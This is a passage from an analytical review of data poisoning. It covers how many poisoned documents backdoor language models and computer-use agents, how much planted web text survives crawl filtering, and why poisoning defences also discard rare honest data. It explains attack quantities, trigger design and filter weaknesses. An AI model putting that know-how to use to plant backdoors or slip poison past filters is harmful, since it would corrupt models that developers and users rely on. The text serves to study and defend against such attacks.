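They then fine-tuned two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. For Llama, they fitted this formula, where n is the size of the fine-tuning set and β is the number of poisoned examples:

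success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

According to the formula, an attack on a set of 100,000 examples needs only about 3.4 more poisoned examples than an attack on a set of 1,000 for the same success rate. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas could fit the same results.

### Competition within a subpopulation

The mixture model suggests a reason why the number could be nearly constant. This is an interpretation, which Souly and colleagues neither proposed nor tested. In the mixture model, poisoned examples compete only with clean examples of the same subpopulation. If that subpopulation has frequency w among n clean documents, and the attacker adds m poisoned ones, then on average:

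poisoned share of the subpopulation ≈ m / (m + wn)

An artificial trigger phrase almost never occurs in clean text, so w is close to 0 and close to 100% of the documents containing the phrase are poisoned, however large n is. For a natural topic, the size of the dataset should matter. If one document in a million is about the topic, a dataset of 100 million documents has 100 clean documents on it, and adding 250 poisoned ones would make 71% of the documents on the topic poisoned. With 10 billion documents, there would be 10,000 clean ones on the topic, and the same 250 would make up 2.4%.

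The fine-tuning experiments fit this reading. The clean data that grew a hundredfold consisted of harmless requests, a different subpopulation from the harmful requests under attack. The number of harmful requests with a proper refusal always equalled the number of poisoned examples. The attack's success therefore stayed about the same while the ratio of poisoned examples to the refusals competing directly with them was also constant. A better test would add many more refusals, some of them to requests containing the trigger.

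Damage to a model's general quality provides a useful contrast, because here poisoned text competes with the whole dataset. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poisoning increased perplexity on clean text. If ε is the poisoned share of the training data, the relative increase was approximately:

increase in perplexity ≈ C × ε^a

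C and a depend on the model's size and on how long it has trained. These runs don't separate the effect of the share of poisoned samples from the effect of their number, since both rise together when the amount of training is fixed. But in the accompanying theory, only the share matters, because the model minimises an average of its loss on clean and poisoned text, weighted by their shares.

Halder and colleagues also prove that the exponent a would normally be 2 if the training objective changed smoothly with ε. Their experiments gave fractional exponents instead, and they propose an explanation based on heavy-tailed data. A learner that limits the influence of extreme examples keeps out some of the poison but loses information from rare clean examples. In their simplified regression model, with one particular heaviness of tail, the best balance between these effects gives an exponent of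 1/2 when data are limited relative to the number of parameters and 1 when data are plentiful. Cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth would reduce the damage to a tenth in the first case and a hundredth in the second.

### Where the interpretation falls short

If a trigger has no clean competition, a fully coupled learner should need only one poisoned example. The language models needed more than 100, so competition can't fully explain the number required. A model may need many repetitions to learn a trigger even when nothing contradicts it, as with rarely stated facts. The number also depends on training settings. In a fine-tuning test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, increased the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

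Clean examples without the trigger can also weaken a backdoor, although in the mixture model they belong to other subpopulations. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, further pretraining on clean text slowly reduced the language-switching behaviour. Fine-tuning on about 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut its success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. The model apparently either generalised from these examples to inputs with the trigger or partly forgot the poisoned examples.

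More complex behaviour seems to require far more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied models that operate a computer by issuing commands, and poisoned the pretraining data to try to make them run a malicious command when a trigger appeared. After ordinary post-training on clean data, 2,500 poisoned documents produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, with 32 attempts at each. About 50,000 documents did no better, at 0.8%. At a poisoned share of 0.1%, or roughly 500,000 documents, the figure was 20%. Each result comes from a single run, but together they show that a few hundred documents are not enough for every behaviour. They don't show that a fixed share is necessary, because all the runs used a dataset of 100 billion tokens, so the number and share of poisoned documents changed together.

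Hu and colleagues also compared an artificial trigger with text that could occur naturally on the target's computers. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model issued the malicious command on 92.7% of prompts with the natural text and 10.5% with the artificial string. Competition from clean examples alone would not explain this difference, because the artificial string should then have been at least as effective. The tests added the artificial string to unrelated tasks, while the natural text was part of the user's request. The model may therefore have treated prompts with the artificial string as ordinary tasks, for which post-training had supplied many correct examples.

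### Natural topics without a trigger

An attacker can also target a subject that users raise on their own. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) distinguish triggers made of fixed strings from those defined by a concept. They use the term "identity trigger" for attacks that leave the user's input unchanged, and subpopulation attacks on classifiers fit this definition. When the target is a natural topic, the training data usually also contains clean examples of it, which compete with the poisoned ones.

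For image generators, that competition can be weak. *Nightshade* (2023) points out that a model may train on millions or billions of images but have only thousands for any one concept. It calls this "concept sparsity" and says it makes attacks on single concepts feasible. In a simple version of the attack, 500 to 1,000 mislabelled images were enough to corrupt the pictures a model produced for a concept such as "dog". If a concept had 5,000 clean images, that would be only one poisoned image for every five to ten clean ones. False examples might then do damage without being a majority, as in the experiments on classifiers.

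*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a study in which Alber and colleagues replaced or added enough text for medical misinformation to make up 0.001% of a language model's training data. Harmful completions rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. If the medical subject made up 0.01% of the data, to take an invented figure, the misinformation would equal a tenth of everything on the subject. A share of the whole dataset is therefore a poor measure of how common false claims are relative to true ones. We would also expect unchanged benchmark scores if the damage was confined to a small part of the model's knowledge.

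*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) is a clearer case, because we know how many clean examples were mixed with the poisoned ones. It fine-tuned 12 models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 clean examples and ten poisoned ones. The poisoned examples were meant to make the models insert a chosen word, or a word of a chosen type, whenever they wrote a poem or a certain kind of story. The attack needed no trigger beyond the task itself.

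The attacks succeeded 38.8% of the time on poems, averaged across models and settings, and 22.0% and 12.3% of the time on the two story tasks. In the most vulnerable of 16 settings, the attacks on poems succeeded more than 70% of the time against 11 of the 12 models. The unwanted words appeared in only 0.47% of outputs for other tasks on average, though the rate reached 6.6% in one setting.

The ten poisoned examples made up about 1% of the fine-tuning set, but they were its only examples of the target task, since the 1,000 clean examples came from 20 other tasks. This supports the mixture reading, because the poisoned examples could have a large effect without competing with any clean poems. However, the pretraining data presumably included plenty of poems, which could be one reason why the average success rate was far below 100%. Adding clean poems to the fine-tuning set would show how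 much competition matters at that stage.

Neither the number nor the share of poisoned examples explains how much the attack's success varied with the training method. Sun and colleagues obtained a mean success rate of 43.1% with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and 4.7% when they trained all the parameters. They suggest that training fewer parameters concentrates the poisoned signal. But they also used a learning rate ten times as high with LoRA, and in experiments by Souly and colleagues, a higher learning rate reduced the number of poisoned examples needed.

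Words that were common in pretraining data, such as "birds" and "1997", were easier to plant than "Guatemala" or "Michael Jackson", though four words are too few to establish that frequency was the cause. The mixture reading doesn't predict this difference, because it concerns competition for the input, not how familiar the output is. Model size had no significant effect in *PoisonForge*, but larger models were consistently more vulnerable in the experiments by Hu and colleagues.

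### Number and share in claims about brands

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing claims that one of two competing companies was better, then measured how often each model preferred a statement favouring that company. The paper reports only the poisoned share of the data, but each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so we can calculate the number of poisoned tokens and compare number with share.

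| Parameters | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Shift in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 points |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

The shift follows the number of poisoned tokens much more closely than their share of the data. The larger model trained on 11 times as much text as the smaller one, but with nearly the same number of poisoned tokens it shifted about as much. This extends the pattern found by Souly and colleagues to a natural topic. It fits poorly with the mixture reading if clean text about the companies grew with the dataset. One possible explanation is that ordinary web text rarely says which of two companies is better, so little clean text competed with the poisoned text. Another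 is that the larger model learned more from each poisoned example. The measurements are also noisy, with only 20 held-out comparisons for each of three pairs of companies.

Most of the shift disappeared after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to answer users. At a poisoned share of 0.1%, the smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, and the largest kept 2.6 of 19.0. Larger models lost more of the effect, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models retained their backdoors better. The two studies planted very different behaviour, so neither trend can be safely extended to much larger models.

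### How much planted text reaches the training data

Text on the web still has to get through collection and filtering before it can affect a model. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text that outsiders add to public discussions would survive this process. They used saved web pages from Common Crawl and an openly available filtering system for English text:

| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
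| The page has a public discussion | 3.4% |
| The added text survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes all the filters | 5.5% |
| All three stages | 0.13% |

The paper's introduction gives the final figure as 0.15% rather than 0.13%. The filters passed 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments, so most of the planted text was lost because its pages would have been rejected anyway. Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one large training corpus, but that comparison unrealistically assumes an attacker who reaches every suitable page. For an attacker who ignores unsuitable pages, 0.13% understates the survival rate, since about 4% of the text on pages with discussions survives the later stages.

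These estimates come from simulations on saved pages. They do not account for moderators and spam filters, which would remove some text before anyone collected it, and other developers may filter the collected text more or less strictly. Even so, a survival rate well below 1% may not offer much protection if a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model.

Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training. In a separate test, natural-sounding claims survived rewriting in 65% of documents. Random characters and exact repetitions survived in about 1%, and an artificial trigger attached to harmful answers survived in 6.7%. Rewriting may remove many of the artificial triggers that clean text does not counteract, but leave most false claims about real subjects in place.

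### Smaller languages

Graf and colleagues argue that languages with little text online may be more exposed because an attacker could more easily saturate them with false claims, but they did not test this. Suppose a crawl contains a billion pages, with 40% in English and one in 100,000 in Faroese. Then 250 planted pages would equal 2.5% of the Faroese pages but less than 0.0001% of the English ones. The planted pages might easily outnumber the genuine Faroese pages on a particular subject, such as a vaccine.

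Whether this makes Faroese more vulnerable depends on what makes an attack succeed. For an artificial trigger, 250 documents might be enough in either language, so the small amount of Faroese text would make little difference. For a claim about a real subject, the small amount would matter if the model learned the subject separately in each language. A model that connects Faroese and English text on the same subject could still benefit from accurate English pages. A smaller language also has fewer pages where outsiders can add text. The survival estimates apply only to English because the filters removed pages in other languages.

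## Why defences confuse poisoned data with rare data

A developer who suspects poisoning can try to remove the false examples from the training set. Since nobody knows which examples are false, most filters remove whatever looks unusual, such as examples that the classifier gets badly wrong. Honest examples from rare subpopulations are unusual too, so a filter may discard them along with the poison. Other defences let some poison through but limit how much a few examples can change the model. This also limits what the model can learn from a few honest examples.

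### One threshold

Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples, of which 50 are poisoned and 150 are honest examples of rare kinds. A developer trains a classifier and removes every example with a loss above some threshold. The removal rates here are invented:

| | In the training set | Share removed | Number removed | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, common | 9,800 | 1% | 98 | 9,702 |
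| Honest, rare | 150 | 60% | 90 | 60 |
| Poisoned | 50 | 80% | 40 | 10 |

The filter removes 80% of the poison and only 1.9% of the honest data, but that 1.9% includes 60% of the rare examples. Losing them would barely change the test score, because rare examples make up only 1.5% of the honest data. A higher threshold would keep more of them, but also more of the poison.

For the group under attack, what matters most is the ratio of false to honest examples:

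ratio after filtering = ratio before × (1 − share of false examples removed) / (1 − share of honest examples removed)

If all 50 false examples target a group with 40 honest ones, the filter leaves 10 false examples and 16 honest ones. The honest labels then outnumber the false ones, so the filter may defeat the attack even though it discards most of the group's honest data. If it removed false and honest examples at the same rate, their ratio would not change.

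However, the losses come from a classifier trained on the poisoned data. With 50 false labels and 40 correct ones, the classifier may already have learned the false label. The correctly labelled examples would then have the higher loss, and the filter would remove them first.

### Four filters against subpopulation poisoning

Jagielski and colleagues produced this failure in a small simulation with three subpopulations of 20 points each. They added 30 poisoned points to one subpopulation and applied a filter called TRIM, which trains a model, sets aside the examples with the highest loss, retrains on the rest and repeats. TRIM removed clean points instead of poisoned ones and made the damage worse.

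They also tested TRIM and three other filters on trained networks. (A fifth, ILTM, is equivalent to TRIM for general models.) SEVER removes examples whose gradients pull the model in an unusual direction. Activation clustering sorts the examples of each class by the network's activations and looks for a separate cluster of poison. Spectral signatures scores examples by how far they stand out along the main direction of variation in the network's representation.

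A subpopulation attack may produce none of these signals. A photograph of a kiwi labelled "frog" is ordinary apart from its label. Its loss is high and its gradient unusual only until the network learns the false label. It may fall in a separate cluster from the real frogs, but so may correctly labelled photographs of unusual frogs. Sixty kiwis among 5,000 frogs may also add too little variation to affect the main direction.

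To test TRIM and SEVER, the researchers attacked the most vulnerable clusters of faces in UTKFace and trained only the last layer of the network. The table shows target damage in percentage points, averaged over the four clusters they list at each attack size.

| False examples, relative to the group | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many | 13.0 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| The same number | 19.0 | 13.8 | 9.3 |
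| Twice as many | 33.0 | 12.3 | 17.5 |

These averages are better than the paper's discussion suggests. The paper says that damage stays about the same or increases in many cases, but with TRIM this happened in three of the 12. At the largest attack size, TRIM fully protected one group, reducing the damage from 48 points to −2. It reduced the damage to another group from 31 points to 6, but increased the damage to a third from 24 to 26.

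The averages probably overstate how well the filters work. The researchers set both filters to remove exactly the number of false examples present, which a developer would not know. They also chose the groups that had suffered the most damage without a defence. Some of that damage was probably due to chance and would have shrunk on retraining even without a filter. On film reviews, TRIM did not reduce the damage with the smaller model and reduced it by only about 8% with the larger one.

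The other two filters did worse. In each test, the researchers attacked the most vulnerable group:

| | Poison removed | Training set removed | Damage before | Damage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, faces | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 | 18.8 |
| Spectral signatures, faces | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 | 29.0 |
| Activation clustering, reviews | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 | 47.7 |
| Spectral signatures, reviews | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 | 51.7 |

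Spectral signatures removed a smaller share of the poisoned reviews than of the training set as a whole, so removing reviews at random would have worked slightly better. Activation clustering removed all the poisoned face images, but it discarded about 1,800 images to remove a few dozen. The targeted group still lost nearly as much accuracy as it had without the defence, which Jagielski and colleagues attribute to the loss of so much training data.

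### What happens to the rare groups

*Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much clean rare data a defence removes. The researchers poisoned 1% or 2% of the training examples in Waterbirds and CelebA, then applied EPIc, a filter that repeatedly removes examples whose gradients are isolated from the rest. EPIc removed nearly all the poison in most tests, but it removed waterbirds on land at about the same rate. It removed a smaller share of landbirds on water, a group more than three times as large, and a far smaller share of the common groups.

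To isolate the effect of losing these images, the researchers also ran a version of EPIc that could not remove examples from rare groups. The table compares worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset and attack | Rare groups protected | Ordinary EPIc |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0% | 55.8% |
| Waterbirds, subpopulation attack | 59.1% | 55.3% |
| Waterbirds, attack on chosen images | 50.2% | 43.5% |
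| CelebA, backdoor | 54.8% | 40.5% |

Overall accuracy differed by at most 1.2 points, so it barely reflected the damage. Each figure is an average of three runs, and only the CelebA difference is clearly larger than the variation between runs. Protecting the rare groups did not help the attacker, whose success rate stayed below 1% in three of the tests and at 13.3% in the other. A filter can therefore spare rare groups without letting the attack succeed, at least when the developer has group labels and the attacker has not taken the false examples from the protected groups.

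The same confusion affects methods designed to help rare groups. In these experiments, Just Train Twice gave extra weight to 95–97% of the rarest group, but also to 98–100% of the poison. On CelebA, a backdoor succeeded 97.7% of the time, but only 0.3% of the time when the researchers kept the poison out of the examples given extra weight. Combining EPIc with a group-robustness method did not solve the problem. Strong filtering left too few rare examples for the group-robustness method to help, and with weak filtering that method amplified the remaining poison.

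Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove a theorem about loss, which assumes that the attacker relabels examples from the group that the network classifies most confidently, and that the network's probabilities vary little within each group. Under these assumptions, the poison will almost always have a higher loss than clean examples, including rare ones. They present this as an impossibility result for separating poison from rare examples. The theorem does show that a method which adds weight to high-loss examples will add weight to the poison. But it also implies that a filter with a high enough loss threshold would remove the poison and keep the rare examples.

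The theorem's conditions are strict. If the network gives rare examples an average probability of 50% for their labels and poisoned examples 10%, the theorem guarantees the right order 90% of the time only if the standard deviation within each group is below about 5 percentage points. The theorem also assumes that the network has not learned the false labels, so it does not cover attacks like the one in which TRIM removed the honest points.

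### Newer filters and verified examples

A filter could instead look for features that an attack needs in order to work. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reason that a small set of poisoned examples must reinforce one another to change a model. In image-text data, for example, the attacker may have to repeat a phrase alongside many different pictures. Their method ranks image-text pairs by six features, such as how common their phrases are and whether pairs with similar images also have similar texts. It then looks for pairs near the top of several rankings, because honest long-tail pairs can look extreme on one feature.

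Across 19 combinations of attack and training setup, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. At those rates, a dataset with 1,000 poisoned pairs and 999,000 clean ones would lose about 54,000 clean pairs and keep 16 poisoned ones. The average does not show how many of those clean pairs would be rare. In 13 of the 19 combinations, the attack's measured effect after filtering was at most 1%. *TraceGuard* also reports that the method removes data from collections with no poison, and that attackers who know how it works can evade it.

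Some defences compare the training data with examples that people have verified. *SAGE* (2026) lists methods that need between 100 and 10,000 verified images. For one of them, accuracy falls from roughly 0.9 to 0.7 as the verified set shrinks from 20% of the training data towards 0.5%. In CIFAR-10, 0.5% is 250 images. If one image in a thousand shows a kiwi, a random set of 250 has a 78% chance of containing none, in which case the filter would have no verified example of a clean kiwi image.

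Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest balancing the verified set across groups, but they have not tested this, and it requires knowing the groups. *SAGE* proposes using verified examples of both clean and poisoned data, since investigations of past incidents produce both. This could help separate a rare group from an attack on it, if investigators have already found some of the poison.

### Training separate models and taking a vote

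A filter offers no guarantee against an attack its designers did not foresee. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) instead divides the training set into k separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example's content, so adding or removing one example changes only one part and at most one vote.

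Suppose there are 250 models, and 151 label a photograph "bird" while 60 label it "frog". Each false example can take at most one vote from "bird" and give it to "frog". After 45 of them, "bird" still wins by 106 to 105. In general, the prediction cannot change if:

examples added or removed < (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

Changing an existing label counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another. The guarantee covers every attack within the limit, including backdoors. Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee by using each example to train several models.

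Splitting the training data among models that vote makes it hard to classify subpopulations with only one training example. If the training set has one kiwi on snow, only one of the 250 models is trained on it. Suppose there are two possible labels and the other 249 models have to guess. If their guesses are independent, that one clean example raises the accuracy of the vote on kiwis on snow from 50% to about 52.5%. Thirty clean examples, each used to train a different model, would raise it to about 98%. But models trained on similar data are likely to make the same guess. If they all guess "frog" because of the background, more than half of the models would need clean examples to change the result.

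False examples gain influence in the same way as genuine rare ones. Voting among models protects against a false singleton, the only example of its kind, by nearly ignoring all singletons, which is a drawback when singletons carry useful information. The robustness guarantee is weakest for rare inputs whose labels can't be inferred from other kinds of example, because the models' votes are split and the margin is therefore small.

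In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) measured how much accuracy falls when the training data is split into parts and a model trained on each part votes on the label. On a version of ImageNet with small images, a single network got 52.5% of test images right. Accuracy fell to 35.9% with three parts and to 18.3% with 16. Each of the 16 models had only about 80 images per class and was also a narrower network, so not all of the drop comes from having less data. Even a unanimous vote of 16 models guarantees protection against at most eight changes in a training set of 1.28 million images.

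In practice, the vote stopped somewhat larger attacks. With 32 poisoned images, a backdoor succeeded 70% of the time against the single network and 23% against the 16 models. With 384 poisoned images, the rates were 98% and 97%. In the smaller attack, each model had only about two poisoned images, apparently too few to learn from. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Splitting the data keeps the share about the same but reduces the number each model sees.

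### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Accuracy limits how many parts a developer can use, since each part must contain enough examples to learn the task. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that this limits every defence, not only voting. Let n be the size of the training set, and let m be the smallest number of clean examples from which the best learner can usually classify a particular input correctly. They conjecture that:

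number of poisoned examples any defence can tolerate ≤ constant × n/m

Beyond that number, an attacker who knows the clean data distribution and can both add and remove examples can reduce accuracy on that input to chance. Intuitively, if more than about one example in m is poisoned, a random sample large enough to learn from will usually include some poison.

Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for three kinds of task. In one, the examples of each class form a bell-shaped cluster. In another, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to match each group to its label. The third, which they call instance memorisation, has m equally common inputs whose labels are independent of one another. A learner needs on the order of m examples to have a good chance of seeing a particular input. In a training set of n examples, changing about n/m of them is enough to defeat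 any defence on that input.

Instance memorisation closely resembles Feldman's model when its labels are independent. For a subpopulation of frequency α with no help from other subpopulations, a learner needs about 1/α examples to see one member, so:

n/m ≈ αn

The limit on poisoned examples is of the same order as the number of members the subpopulation is expected to have in the training set. For a subpopulation expected to appear once, the limit is therefore of order one, whatever the size of the dataset. This agrees with the majority-vote theorems, in which an attacker only has to outnumber the unpoisoned labels.

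If other subpopulations do help, m is smaller and the limit is higher. Suppose a learner can recognise kiwis on snow after seeing 500 varied photographs of other animals. With 50,000 training examples, n/m is then 100, even if only two or three show a kiwi on snow. The conjecture does not give the constant, so these numbers are not exact.

If the conjecture is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that each model uses the most data-efficient learner and each part has about m examples. But m differs between inputs, so no single way of splitting the data suits them all. A common bird might need 100 examples and allow 500 parts, while a singleton with no related examples needs the whole dataset in one part.

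Wang and colleagues also show that more efficient learning improves the defence. Training on altered copies of each image roughly doubled the number of poisoned examples that voting could tolerate on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on a set of traffic-sign images, at similar accuracy. Pretraining might help in the same way, as long as the pretraining data is not poisoned too.

### Privacy training as a defence

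Differential privacy limits the influence of every training example, whether poisoned or genuine, so the limit that protects against poisoning also lowers accuracy on rare subpopulations. Suppose a network trained on clean data mislabels a particular kiwi in 10% of training runs. At ε = 1, one poisoned example can raise that error rate to at most 27% and two can raise it to at most 74%, but there is no guarantee against three. The same limits apply to the network's accuracy on a rare subpopulation with ten possible labels when it learns from one, two or three genuine examples.

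The noise in private training can protect against more examples than these limits suggest, but probably not against hundreds with similar gradients. In the MNIST calculation for DP-SGD, one example could have an effect about 0.7 times the noise. By the same formula, 250 examples with matching gradients could have an effect about 165 times the noise. Private training at that setting might hide the effect of one poisoned example but not stop an attack of the size that Souly and colleagues used.

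*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) combines privacy training with a filter and tests it on handwritten digits coloured red or blue, where each class has a common colour and a rare one. The filter removed more digits in the rare colour and lowered accuracy on them more. The researchers then planted a test example and measured how much a model trained without the filter revealed about it, as a lower bound on ε. The bound was 1.145 for a digit in the rare colour and 0.043 for one in the common colour, even though a quarter of each class had the rare colour. The experiment did not test poisoning, but it suggests that a filter for examples with unusual influence will tend to remove minority examples.

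### Checking sources, removing copies and adding clean data

A provenance check filters examples by source instead of by how unusual they are, so in principle it can keep an honest rare example and reject a false one. Whether it does depends on the rule. If a developer accepts a fact only when two independent sources state it, the rule removes every honest fact that has only one source. If the developer accepts only well-known websites, rare topics may lose coverage because much of the material about them is on obscure sites. Limiting how many documents one source can contribute on a topic would do less harm, though an attacker could use several sources.

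Removing duplicates does not affect singletons, since they have no copies, and it would reduce 250 copies of the same false article to one. It would do little against the attacks of Jagielski and colleagues, who used different images with the same wrong label, or against an attacker who rewords each article. If "duplicate" is defined loosely, it can also remove legitimate examples, such as two photographs of the same rare bird taken moments apart.

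Adding verified examples of a rare topic helps with both problems, because it gives the model more to learn from and reduces the share of false examples. If an attacker has planted 250 false documents on a topic, the developer needs 2,250 accurate ones to reduce the false share to 10%. That is a tiny addition to a dataset of billions, but the developer has to know which topic needs it. Covering 1,000 topics to the same level could take 2.25 million verified documents. Having more accurate examples than false ones may not be enough either. In experiments by Jagielski and colleagues, the worst-hit groups lost accuracy even when true labels outnumbered false ones two to one.

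Clean data on a topic may not remove a backdoor, because almost none of it contains the trigger, but it can help people notice an attack on the topic itself. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a varied, carefully annotated validation set could reveal subpopulation attacks that no automatic filter can detect. A developer might need only a few dozen verified examples to notice that the error rate on one group has risen from 10% to 50%, but the examples have to come from that group.
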